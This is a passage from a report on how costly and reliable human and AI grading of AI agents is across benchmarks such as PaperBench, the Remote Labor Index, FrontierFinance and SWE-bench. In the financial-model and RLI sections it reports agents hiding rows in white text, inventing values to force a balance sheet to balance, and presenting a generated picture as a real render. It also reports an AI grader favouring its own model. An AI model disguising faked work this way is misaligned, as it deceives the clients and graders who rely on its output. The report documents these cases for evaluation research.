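| SimpleJudge with o1 | $830 | $536,000 |
| SimpleJudge with o3-mini | $66 | $43,000 |

Even at 12 hours per attempt, expert grading would have taken about 7,750 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. A 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400 in model fees. Expert grading would have cost three times that, while grading with o3-mini cost about a sixth as much as the attempt.

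Starace and colleagues offer two ways to make grading cheaper still. The first is a code-only version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the run on a fresh machine and grades only the code criteria. This cuts grading to about $10 per attempt, but SimpleJudge is least accurate on the code criteria. Code-only scores are also much higher than scores on the full benchmark and predict them poorly, with a correlation of 0.48 for o1. With the same agent software, o1 scored 43.4 percent on the code-only version and 24.4 percent on the full benchmark.

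The other way is to merge criteria. Below a chosen level of the tree, all the criteria in a branch become one long criterion, and the grader gives it a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. For one submission, Starace and colleagues tried this at several levels:

| Separate judgments | Score from the AI grader |
|---|---|
| 361 (no merging) | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.48 |
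| 1 | 0.93 |

Reducing the grading to 30 judgments cut its cost to a tenth and raised the score by only five points. With a single judgment, o3-mini gave 93 percent to the same submission, which had earned 25 percent when graded in detail. That is a strong argument against asking o3-mini for an overall grade on code. Both results come from one submission, however, and Starace and colleagues mention other cases where merging judgments worked badly. They expect better models to be able to grade larger branches of the rubric at once.

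### Scores and grading costs since then

The best agent in OpenAI's main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 29.5 percent for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and 33.7 percent for their own system, AiScientist, running on GLM-5. They used GPT-5.4 as the grader, which may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's 2025 result. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 63.5 percent for the model Kimi K2.5 but doesn't specify the version of PaperBench. A score that high probably comes from the code-only version.

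Grading one attempt at each of the 20 papers cost Chen and colleagues about $832, or $42 per attempt. Producing an attempt with AiScientist and GLM-5 cost only $12. AI grading had thus gone from costing a sixth as much as an attempt to costing more than three times as much. Chen and colleagues note that this expense limits how often they can repeat an evaluation. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) avoids the expense by using a small subset of the code-only version, with o3-mini as the grader.

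### Newer tests of AI graders

One way to reduce grading is to replicate less of each paper. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) selected one result from each of 100 papers and had four agents try to reproduce it. Its AI grader, Claude Sonnet 5, treats the agent's report as unverified, traces each number to the command that produced it, and can write scripts to recalculate results from saved outputs. It scores the whole run from 0 to 10, and the result counts as reproduced if the score is 8 or more.

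Three people divided the 396 runs among themselves and graded them without seeing the AI's scores. Against their verdicts, the AI grader had an F1 of 0.82. Salunkhe and colleagues compare this with PaperBench's 0.83, but their figure is for verdicts on whole runs, while PaperBench's is for verdicts on single criteria. The AI grader counted 73 runs as reproduced. If it wrongly accepted as many runs as it wrongly rejected, an F1 of 0.82 implies about 13 errors of each kind (calculated). Only one person graded each run, so the human error rate is again unknown.

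Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, did measure disagreement between humans. They paid researchers with a completed or ongoing PhD £150, plus bonuses, for each ranking of three or six attempts at replicating a figure from a paper. That comes to £25 to £50 per attempt before bonuses, and at least £17,550 for all 117 rankings (calculated).

Falck and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.30 between two humans and 0.19 between the AI grader and a human. Without ties, this means two humans put about 65 percent of pairs in the same order, and the AI grader and a human about 60 percent. These figures are probably lower than they would be for typical work, because the attempts were chosen as those on which two versions of the AI grader disagreed most. Even so, agreement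 this low makes it risky to treat one expert's holistic ranking as the truth.

The AI grader agreed with itself much better, at 0.66. Consistency matters because Falck and colleagues use the grades to train an agent. Each training step involves 80 attempts, each graded three times, with a limit of ten minutes per grade. That is 240 grades and up to 40 hours of grading per step (calculated). Training ran for more than 400 steps, which is too much grading for a team of experts.

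An AI grader can also be too strict. *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026) tests one on replication packages, the code and data that researchers release with a paper. The grader cost $0.71 per report on average and matched the manual grades on 75.4 percent of criteria. Its passes were right 86.4 percent of the time, but only 56.7 percent of the failures it reported were real, partly because its instructions were to mark anything unclear as failed. A human could therefore correct many of its mistakes by rechecking only the failures, but would miss any faults the grader had overlooked.

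Other projects try to leave less to the grader's judgment. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which covers astrophysics papers, requires numerical answers, which count as correct if they fall within a tolerance set by each paper's authors. Experts still read some of the agents' work to check for guessing or cheating. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends replication to fields such as chemistry and photonics. Software checks units, file formats and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades only the criteria that need scientific interpretation.

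Building *PAPERBENCHX* took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work for 93 tasks, or about ten hours per task. This figure is well below the "many tens of hours" for a PaperBench rubric, even though it includes setting up the scientific software and producing a working reference solution. But the tasks are narrower, each covering one key experiment with 34 criteria on average, compared with PaperBench's 416.

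## Remote Labor Index: short human checks of long freelance projects

Graders for the Remote Labor Index (RLI) answered one broad question about each submission, whereas a PaperBench grader works through hundreds of narrow ones. The RLI graders took 11 minutes on average, while the freelancers who originally did the projects took an average of 29 hours. Relative to production time, GDPval's reviews took about 30 to 40 times longer.

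### The projects and the question

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built RLI mostly from work that freelancers had already finished for paying clients. Mazeika and colleagues collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, added a few dozen from elsewhere, and kept 240 after several rounds of review. One client wanted five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, another wanted a browser game in which players merge falling objects, and a third wanted three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts based on a scanned floor plan.

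The mean production time was 28.9 hours and the median 11.5. Some very long projects, the longest at 450 hours, pull up the mean. The mean price was $633 and the median $200. Production times are missing for 16 percent of projects. Where a freelancer gave a range, Mazeika and colleagues used the midpoint.

The reference deliverables were cheap because the researchers bought finished work. Freelancers sold their samples for $41 on average, about 6 percent of the average price of the original job. The researchers then had to replace client names and logos, convert files and rewrite the briefs to a common format. They don't report how many hours this work took.

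The Remote Labor Index also uses projects chosen to be easy to grade. It excludes search engine optimisation, where a grader would have to wait for results, and desktop software, which a web browser can't display. This selection partly explains the short grading times.

Graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Along with that work, they received the brief, the input files and the freelancer's version. They chose one of three verdicts (unacceptable, as good as the freelancer's version, or better) and wrote a justification. The last two verdicts count as a pass, and the share of passes is the "automation rate". Graders were trained to set aside personal taste and to forgive minor flaws in the AI's work if the freelancer's version had similar ones.

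Mazeika and colleagues switched to this holistic judgment after finding per-project rubrics too easy to satisfy. An advertisement for a tree-care company, for example, could meet the requirements for length, voice-over and topics and still look like a beginner's animation. They compare it to reviewing a paper or a grant application. The grader reads the brief, looks at both versions and opens individual files until confident of the verdict.

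### Eleven minutes per judgment

Graders took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge one AI deliverable against the freelancer's, with a limit of 20. They took 17.4 minutes to compare two AI deliverables with each other, with the freelancer's version at hand and a limit of 30 minutes.

These two averages allow a rough estimate of how graders spent their time. Suppose a grader needs a fixed time to read the brief and study the freelancer's version, plus the same amount of time for each AI deliverable. The second deliverable added 6 minutes, and subtracting that from the average for a single deliverable leaves 5.4 minutes for the brief and the freelancer's version. Graders judging a single deliverable may therefore have spent almost half their time learning what the client wanted.

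Dividing the grading time by production time gives very low ratios (all calculated):

| Production time | One judgment | Three judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 28.9 hours | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Median, 11.5 hours | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The mean is the right basis for estimating the effort of grading the whole benchmark, while the median better represents a typical project. The time limit was the same for every project, so the ratio of grading time to production time falls as projects get longer. A grader who used the full 20 minutes on the 450-hour project would have spent less than a thousandth of the time it took to produce.

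Three judgments on each of 240 projects take 137 hours per model. The true figure may be closer to 94 hours, because Mazeika and colleagues mention three votes per project in one place and "2 to 3" in another. If a third grader voted only when the first two disagreed, few projects needed a third vote. Writing 240 rubrics would have taken much longer. Even at a hypothetical three hours each, they would have taken 720 hours, about as long as grading five models at 137 hours each.

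Mazeika and colleagues describe the graders as trained workers and subject experts, but don't report the proportion of each or their pay. Grading one model would cost roughly $3,000 at the freelancers' average rate of about $22 an hour, or $13,700 at $100 an hour. Each AI deliverable cost $2.34 to generate in 2025, so even at $22 an hour, three human votes would have cost about five times as much as the deliverable itself.

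Ranking the agents against one another took additional grading hours. The first paper covers six agents, one of them in two set-ups, which makes 21 pairs. Graders compared each pair on a median of 25 projects. If the average is also close to 25, they made about 525 comparisons, which would take about 305 hours with two votes each. Adding one more agent would take about 100 hours, on top of the 94 to 137 hours needed to measure its automation rate.

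Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page with the current scores, lists manual evaluation as one of the benchmark's limitations because it is too slow and expensive for frequent tests of new agents. The recorded times only partly support this, since ten graders could finish 137 hours of work in two days. Much of the burden probably comes from finding graders who can judge architecture, music and game design, training them, and checking their verdicts.

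### Why the graders were so fast

Most of the AI work in 2025 was easy to reject. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6 percent of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7 percent, corrupted or otherwise faulty files in 17.6 percent, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8 percent. One deliverable could have several of these faults. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next.

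Graders could stop at the first fatal flaw, and no agent passed more than 2.5 percent of projects, so 11.4 minutes is in practice the average time to reject a deliverable. It is almost no evidence of how long a grader needs to confirm that a deliverable is good.

The graders' web-based viewer also helped. It opens dozens of file types, including spreadsheets, layered Photoshop files, 3D models, architectural drawings and playable browser games, so graders didn't have to install or learn the program behind each format. The agents received a list of the supported formats in advance, which cut down on files the graders couldn't open.

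Graders who use a browser-based viewer can also miss faults. A 3D model that looks fine in a browser may be hard to work with, which matters if the client wants to edit it later. An eleven-minute look at the files probably catches most of the faults a client would notice on delivery, but fewer of those that turn up in use.

### What 94.4 percent agreement is worth

Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions and checked the graders' work until agreement reached at least 85 percent on a random subset of projects. With the final instructions, graders agreed 94.4 percent of the time. That is far higher than the 71 percent among GDPval's experts, in large part because nearly all the AI-produced work failed.

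Imagine two graders who never look at the work and each pass 2.5 percent of projects at random. They agree whenever both reject or both pass:

**chance agreement = 0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951**

These two would agree 95.1 percent of the time, slightly more often than RLI's real graders.

The published figures give a better estimate of how well the real graders agreed on good work. The automation rates for the seven agent set-ups in the first paper imply 27 passes among 1,680 deliverables, or 1.6 percent. Any deliverable that two graders both passed had a majority for passing, so two graders can have both passed at most about 16 in every 1,000. This assumes that later checks overturned few passes and that the 94.4 percent describes the same mix of deliverables.

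| Per 1,000 deliverables | Two random graders | RLI's graders (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.6 | at most 16 |
| Only one passes | 48.8 | 56 |
| Both reject | 950.6 | at least 928 |
| Agreement | 95.1% | 94.4% |

On these assumptions, when one grader passed a deliverable, a second grader would agree at most 36 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be at most about 0.33.

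The graders still did much better than guessing. Random votes with the same share of passes would have produced fewer than ten majority passes among the 1,680 deliverables, while the graders' votes produced 27. But a single grader's "yes" was weak evidence, so the project needed the extra votes.

Mazeika and colleagues also audited every case in which graders had rated the AI's work as good as the freelancer's or better. This was necessary because false passes greatly inflate a score when true passes are rare. If graders wrongly accepted 1 percent of the 234 projects that the best agent failed, its score would rise from six passes to about eight, an increase of more than a third. The audit was feasible only because there were so few passes.

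To check for false rejections, two of the researchers regraded one AI deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found none. The true rate could still be above zero. If graders wrongly rejected a share p of deliverables, the chance of finding no errors in 50 would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. This chance is 5 percent when p is 5.8 percent, the upper limit that Mazeika and colleagues report.

That limit is loose compared with the scores. If graders had wrongly rejected 5.8 percent of the best agent's failures, its true automation rate would be about 8 percent instead of 2.5. The sample also probably contained only about one acceptable deliverable in 50, given the pass rates of the time, so the check mainly confirmed that graders had correctly rejected bad work. A more useful check would have concentrated on projects where one grader had voted to pass and the others had not.

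Agreement was much lower when graders compared two AI deliverables and could choose either one or call them equal. Two graders gave the same verdict 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. They picked opposite winners in only 5.9 percent of cases. In the remaining 37 percent, one picked a winner and the other called the deliverables equal.

This amounts to about 75 percent agreement (calculated) under GDPval's scoring, which gives half credit when only one grader calls a tie. That is a little above GDPval's own figure for experts, so RLI's graders don't appear to have lost much consistency by working faster, though frequent ties would inflate the number. The 56.9 percent is the more informative of RLI's two agreement figures because no single verdict was nearly always right in the comparisons.

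### The AI grader that passed too much

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported automation rates of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Humans still graded the work of all three models.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* initially reported a score of 16.1 percent for Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that score covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. The initial score corresponds to 35 passes out of 218, and the later score to 38 out of 240 (calculated).

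The Center had also built an AI grader, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers calibrated it on four earlier models by adjusting a single threshold until its overall pass rate matched the human graders' rate of 3.3 percent. They then used it to grade two models that were not part of the calibration. The percentages below come from the Center, and the project counts are calculated.

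| Model | Passed by humans | Passed by the AI grader | Passes that humans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43) | at least 28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45) | at least 25 |

For each model, humans had thus rejected more than half of the projects that the AI grader passed. Human mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the 5.8 percent limit on false rejections still held, graders would have wrongly rejected at most about 13 of GPT-5.5's projects, less than half of the gap.

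The close match on the earlier models is not evidence of accuracy, because the researchers set the threshold to produce it. A threshold can produce the correct number of passing projects even if the wrong projects pass. A grader that mostly responded to polish could have reached the correct total on the weak models in the calibration set, but it might pass too many projects from newer models, whose work is much more polished.

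In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render is normally an image that software calculates from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with an untextured, misshapen 3D model that could not have produced it. A grader can only tell that the picture isn't a real render by opening the model and comparing the two.

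The Center blames the AI grader's errors on poor computer skills. Proper grading requires operating professional applications, which AI agents do worst, so the grader shares the weaknesses of the agents it assesses. This is plausible, but human graders avoid much of the difficulty by using the web viewer. Giving the AI grader the same viewer would be a fair next test.

The way the newer agents worked may also have contributed. In the July set-up, a second AI agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The revisions removed flaws that an AI critic could detect, so the remaining flaws would tend to be ones that AI systems miss, and an AI grader would probably miss them too. The Center doesn't discuss this possibility, but could test it by grading the unrevised deliverables.

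The AI grader did rank the models well. The Center reports a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. That is encouraging, but it rests on only six models, by the Center's description, and two of them were far ahead of the others. Those two differed by two projects under the AI grader and by five under human graders. The Center concludes that such a grader can help track relative progress but can't replace people in measuring how much work AI can do. Since RLI's main result is an absolute percentage, keeping human graders was the right decision. A score of 18 percent for GPT-5.5 would have badly misled anyone using the index to judge how much freelance work AI could take over.

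### Grading better work

Mazeika and colleagues predicted in 2025 that as AI work improved, grading would take longer and graders would agree less. They suggested more experienced graders and longer time limits as remedies. The July update doesn't give new grading times or agreement figures, so the 11.4-minute figure still comes from grading the much weaker agents of 2025.

Scores have since risen a lot. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites comparisons Anthropic published in November, in which Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on RLI, Opus 5.5 about 21.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent. Hinchcliffe doesn't say who graded the work. All three scores correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which is consistent with grading the full set.

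As a rough estimate, assuming that rejecting a deliverable still takes 11 minutes and accepting one takes the full 20, the average judgment at a pass rate of 41.3 percent would take about 15 minutes. Grading one model with three votes per project would then take 177 hours. If accepting a deliverable took an hour, the average would be 31 minutes and the total 375 hours. Even then, the three judgments for a project would add up to only about 5 percent of the mean production time.

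Rejections will probably take longer as well, since the remaining faults will be harder to find. The Center described Fable 5's engagement ring as much better than earlier attempts. On closer examination, though, the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work, a fault that a hurried grader could easily have missed.

In the July results, success rates were no lower on projects that took humans longer to produce, and if anything were slightly higher, so improvement won't be confined to small jobs that are quick to check. Graders will increasingly have to confirm that large projects with many files are sound, under limits that Mazeika and colleagues set when most of the work was obviously broken.

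The work of auditing passes grows fastest. The first paper had 27 passes across all seven set-ups. Fable 5 alone had 38, and a model that scores 41.3 percent has 99. Rechecking those 99 at a hypothetical 20 minutes each would take 33 hours, about a quarter of the time it took to grade a whole model in 2025.

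## FrontierFinance: grading financial models that take two days to build

The Remote Labor Index's graders could reject most AI work after a short look at the files. A short look reveals much less about a financial model, because a spreadsheet can show the right numbers and still be useless to the person who has to work with it. In April 2026, Krumdick and colleagues, at the AI company Kensho and its owner S&P Global, published FrontierFinance, a benchmark of 25 financial-modelling tasks. People took 18.3 hours on average to build one of these models and more than 2.5 hours to grade one, or about 14 percent as long. (Another benchmark called FrontierFinance, from August 2026, covers written investment research and is a separate project.)

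### The models

A financial model is a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's finances and recalculates when someone changes an assumption. The benchmark has five tasks for each of five types:

- A three-statement model links a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement.
- A discounted cash flow model values a company by the cash it should generate.
- A merger model shows how a takeover would change earnings per share.
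- A lender model tests whether a company can repay its debts.
- A leveraged buyout model estimates the return for investors who buy a company largely with borrowed money.

In one buyout task, an investment firm offers $210 a share for the video-game publisher Electronic Arts, or about $54.6 billion total (calculated). The AI agent must take historical figures from the company's regulatory filings, forecast five years of results, and work out how quickly the company could repay $18 billion of new debt. It must also write a slide memo recommending for or against the deal.

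### What a grader has to trace

Many cells in such a model depend on one another, sometimes in a loop. Suppose a company starts the year with $100 million of debt at 10 percent interest and has $30 million in cash for interest and repayments. The lender charges interest on the average of the opening and closing debt. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

**interest = 10% × (100 + closing debt) ÷ 2**

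**closing debt = 100 − (30 − interest)**

Interest and closing debt each depend on the other. A spreadsheet solves this by starting from a guess and recalculating until the figures settle, here at about $8.9 million of interest and $78.9 million of closing debt.

An agent could also calculate the $8.9 million elsewhere and type it into the cell. The two spreadsheets would look identical until someone raised the interest rate to 12 percent. Interest in the working model would rise to about $10.9 million, while the typed number would stay the same. In the Electronic Arts rubric, interest earns 30 points if it comes from the debt schedule and the model has a working switch for the loop. It earns 15 points if the link exists but nothing handles the loop, and 5 if the agent typed the number in.

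The grader has to follow the other links the same way, from sales to profit, profit to cash, and cash to debt and the investors' return. Some faults are hard to spot. One agent imitated a standard spreadsheet feature with about 88 hidden rows, partly in white text. Other models contained values invented only to make the balance sheet balance.

A financial model's own error checks are no substitute for this work. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of financial spreadsheets, describes a summary cell that showed "OK" even when some of the checks below it had broken, because its formula counted cells containing "FAIL" and ignored spreadsheet errors. A grader who relied on that cell would have missed the broken checks.

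### How many decisions the rubric requires

The public dataset lists up to 141 criteria for a model type and 491 across all five types, but graders make far fewer decisions than that. In the Electronic Arts rubric, most of the 141 lines describe the different scores an item can receive. The rubric has one opening check and 37 scored items, so a grader spending 2.5 hours on a deliverable would have about four minutes for each. PaperBench's 12-hour assumption allowed 1.7 minutes per criterion.

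Graders spend some of those minutes reading the investment memo rather than tracing formulas. The memo accounts for about a fifth of the available points (calculated), and graders have to judge whether its arguments and risks are specific to the company.

Designing the benchmark took about 27.5 hours for each model type, or some 138 hours in total (calculated). This averages 5.5 hours per task, because the five tasks of each type share a rubric. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate rubric for each of 100 investment-banking tasks, with 150 criteria on average. Bankers spent more than 5,700 hours on that benchmark, or 57 per task (calculated). Those hours include completing the tasks and several rounds of review, so the separate rubrics explain only part of the difference.

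### What the 50 hours of grading cover

Because of the cost, people built and graded models for only 10 of the 25 tasks, two of each type. Building took more than 180 hours and grading more than 50. Graders assessed three versions of each task, made by a finance professional, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The number of graders varied:

| Deliverables | Number | Graders for each | Separate gradings (calculated) |
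|---|---|---|---|
| AI-built: cash flow, merger and lender models | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| AI-built: three-statement and buyout models | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Built by professionals | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | – | 58 |

If each of the 58 gradings took 2.5 hours, the total would be 145 hours, almost three times the published 50 hours. The published total equals 2.5 hours for each of the 20 AI-built models, so the 2.5 hours may be the combined time of the two or three people who graded a model. Or it may be one person's time, with the total counting only one grader per model.

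| Meaning of "2.5 hours" | One grader's time | All graders of one AI-built model |
|---|---|---|
| Combined time of all graders | about 1 hour (6% of production time) | 2.5 hours (14%) |
| One grader's time | 2.5 hours (14%) | 6 hours (33%) |

The combined reading fits the total better, since otherwise graders would have spent 120 hours on the AI-built models alone. On that reading, the 14 percent figure measures the time needed for a verdict based on several opinions, and a single opinion takes less than half as long.

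Colleagues of the researchers graded the AI's work. These graders had finance degrees and two to three years of experience with financial data, mostly making templates rather than building models from scratch. A finance analyst guided them and checked their scorecards. A finance expert graded the human-built models, so part of any difference between human and AI scores could come from the graders.

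Nobody received separate pay for building or grading, so the project has no wage figures, but grading was clearly more expensive than generating the AI's work. An average run cost $14.84 with GPT-5.4 and $16.00 with Opus 4.6. Grading took 2.5 hours per financial model, so it costs more than either run at any wage above $6.40 an hour (calculated).

### How closely the graders agreed

Different graders' scores had a correlation of 0.986 with each other and 0.965 with the lead expert's. Krumdick and colleagues found that the remaining disagreements were mostly about whether someone else could check and maintain the model, and rarely about numbers.

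These figures are impressive but easy to misread. If one grader gives three models 40, 60 and 80 points and another gives them 50, 70 and 90, the correlation is 1, even though the second grader scored every model 10 points higher. Graders can also disagree in opposite directions on individual items and still arrive at similar totals. And the graders worked under one analyst's guidance, which would tend to bring their scores together.

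In a stricter test by Lau and colleagues, two experienced bankers independently marked 1,356 criteria as passed or failed and agreed on 84.6 percent. That figure is probably a better guide to how often two people will agree on a single item in a financial rubric.

### The opening check

The rubric starts with a pass-or-fail check on company filings and financial periods, which can reduce the whole deliverable's score to zero. Electronic Arts' financial year ends in March, so its "2025" results cover a different twelve months from calendar 2025. An agent that confuses the two will build every forecast on the wrong base.

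Most of the financial models GPT-5.4 built evidently passed the check. The AI grader gave them an average of 87.5 out of 100, so at most three of the 25 tasks could have scored zero (calculated).

### Repair or rebuild

The graders also judged whether each financial model was worth repairing or would have to be rebuilt, because a manager can't tell that from a score. They would have rebuilt two of GPT-5.4's ten models, six of Opus 4.6's and one of the human experts'.

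This verdict fills a gap in GDPval's "fix it yourself" formula, which assumes that a professional redoes every losing deliverable from scratch. A rough calculation with FrontierFinance's figures shows how much the distinction matters:

| Hours per task (calculated) | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Grading | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rebuilding, averaged over ten tasks | 3.7 | 11.0 |
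| Total before repairs | 7.2 | 14.2 |
| Longest average repair that still saves time | 13.9 | 10.3 |

With GPT-5.4, a professional could spend almost 14 hours repairing each usable model without taking longer overall than building all of them by hand. With Opus 4.6, the limit is about ten hours for each of the four usable models. FrontierFinance didn't measure repair times, which would be the most useful addition to the benchmark.

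Ten tasks are too few for a firm ranking of the two systems. If both were equally likely to need rebuilding, a gap at least as wide as two against six would occur about 17 percent of the time (calculated). The verdicts may also be less consistent than the rubric scores. Lau and colleagues asked bankers a similar question, and also asked how close each deliverable was to being ready to send. When one banker answered favourably, a second agreed well under half the time.

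### The estimate that was too low

The finance professional's advance estimates of production time ranged from 8 to 16 hours and averaged 12.5, while the measured times ranged from 6.5 to 35 hours. Grading time was 14 percent of the measured production time and 20 percent of the average estimate.

Besides the unfamiliar rubrics, Krumdick and colleagues mention the slide decks and the detail of the forecasts as reasons for the longer times. Practice saved time on the lender model, which took the analysts only about 6.5 to 7.5 hours. They had already built the buyout model, which uses much of the same logic. The lender model would probably have taken longer if they had built it first.

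The analysts might finish sooner in a bank, because for this study they had to work without their usual spreadsheet plug-ins so that their tools resembled the agents'. The true ratio would then be somewhat above 14 percent. But 18.3 hours is the right figure for the work that FrontierFinance graded.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. If every grading took 2.5 hours, that would be 38 percent of the shortest production time and 7 percent of the longest (calculated).

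### The AI grader

Krumdick and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score all 25 tasks. They also checked how well its scores matched human grades. Without the rubric, it opened the spreadsheet and gave one score from 0 to 100, and the correlation with the human grades was only 0.20. With the rubric, the correlation rose to about 0.63.

The rubric probably accounts for most of the difference, but someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions for the version without it. A banker's one-page summary of what to look for might have narrowed the gap. The test is also small. If it covered all 30 deliverables that people graded, the true correlation with a rubric could plausibly be between 0.34 and 0.81 (calculated).

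Even 0.63 leaves the AI grader far behind the human graders. It consistently scored AI-built models too highly, and Krumdick and colleagues report a bias towards its own model's output. It gave Sonnet 4.6 an average of 84.0, one point more than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's larger model. People graded no work by Sonnet, so the human scores can't show how large the bias is. Generous scores are a serious problem here because Krumdick and colleagues consider a gap of as little as 6 percent between AI and human work important in practice.

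Later AI graders have done better on similar work. BankerToolBench's grader matched the bankers' agreed verdict on 88.2 percent of criteria, at about $0.50 per task. This is higher than the 84.6 percent agreement between two individual bankers, but the comparison favors the AI grader because a third banker had settled disputed cases in the agreed verdict, making it more consistent than one person's opinion.

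The rubric matters for human graders too. In a separate test without a rubric, Lau and colleagues had bankers choose the better of two deliverables. Many later admitted that they hadn't checked whether key values came from formulas, a basic requirement in their profession.

In October 2026, Poeltl and colleagues reported 96.4 percent accuracy for a grader based on GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of the criteria experts had passed and missed 11.1 percent of the faults they had found. These rates imply that about a fifth of the criteria were violated, so a grader that passed every criterion would have been about 81 percent accurate (calculated).

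To check whether graders favour models from their own family, Poeltl and colleagues also regraded 303 spreadsheets with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Fable trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 11.3 points with the OpenAI grader and by 11.6 points with Fable as the grader. Favouritism should have narrowed the gap when Fable did the grading, so the bias in FrontierFinance is not inevitable.

The human check behind the 96.4 percent figure covered only 12 spreadsheets because Poeltl and colleagues found expert grading "extremely time-consuming". FrontierFinance's public dataset includes the rubrics but no working automated scorer, so anyone testing a new system on it has to build an AI grader or find people to grade the spreadsheets.

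## SWE-Lancer and ProfBench: expert work done before grading starts

People spent hours grading each AI-built financial model in FrontierFinance, even though its rubrics were written in advance. Other projects try to do all the expert work in advance, so that grading another attempt takes no expert time. For SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of freelance software jobs, engineers wrote tests that a computer runs. For ProfBench, NVIDIA's benchmark of professional reports, experts wrote criteria that an AI grader applies.

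### Software tests in place of a grader

SWE-Lancer contains more than 1,400 jobs for which freelancers earned roughly $1 million in total, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026). The average is about $700 per job (calculated). Because the payouts are known, OpenAI can express an agent's score as the money it would have earned.

Some SWE-Lancer jobs require the agent to write working code. A human grader would need to install the changed program, try it out and probably read the code. SWE-Lancer instead uses end-to-end tests, which operate the program the way a user would.

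Suppose a client reports that an expense app shows the wrong total after a change of currency. An end-to-end test opens the app, enters an expense, switches the currency and compares the total on the screen with the correct one. It should fail on the original program and pass once someone fixes the fault. A good end-to-end test accepts any correct fix because it checks only how the program behaves. A unit test, which runs one small piece of code, can reject a correct fix just because the programmer organised the code differently.

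In SWE-Lancer's "manager" tasks, the agent chooses between several proposals for the same job. Its choice counts as correct if it matches the original hiring manager's. Grading this way takes almost no expert time, because the manager had to choose anyway. But it is a weaker standard, since the manager may have turned down a proposal that would have worked just as well, and an agent that picks at random from four proposals will be right a quarter of the time.

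*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked SWE-Lancer and nine other benchmarks against a list of good practices. The assessment credits SWE-Lancer with tests that human experts verified, but it doesn't cover the engineers' hours or pay. It also found that the tests use fixed time limits, so correct work could fail on a slow computer. More seriously, it found that an agent could score 100 percent without solving any tasks.

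### Why the experts had to come back

A test can reject good work or accept bad work, and an engineer who only confirms that the official solution passes will miss both faults.

*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering software tasks, describes a fuller check of its grading programs. Each program must accept the official solution, accept other valid solutions where a task has several, and reject deliberately flawed submissions. A second person reviews the labels without seeing the program's verdicts. In the audit, the programs accepted all 96 official solutions (after some repairs) and all 40 alternatives, and rejected all 42 flawed submissions. The flawed submissions were easy to catch, though, because half were empty and the other half reported results without the files to support them.

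SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real faults in public software projects, provides the best record of what happens without thorough checks. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, about 5,100 reviews in total (calculated), and kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified. *REAP* (2026), a benchmark built from programmers' everyday use of a coding agent, reports that 90 engineers shared the reviewing.

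Expert approval did not catch every serious fault. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that experts had approved but its o3 model did not solve consistently. *Beyond Code Generation* reports that 59.4 percent of them had serious faults in the tests or the task description. That is 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the 500 that experts had approved (calculated).

Tests that reject correct work matter more as models improve. If 10 of 100 tasks have such tests, a model that passes 30 tasks has 70 failures, and the faulty tests explain at most 10 of them. A model that passes 88 has only 12 failures, and the faulty tests may explain 10 of them.

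The successor, SWE-Bench Pro, had the same problem. OpenAI audited it with AI agents, then had five engineers independently review every task the agents flagged. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report OpenAI's estimate that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. They repaired the benchmark themselves and, unusually, published the hours they spent on it.

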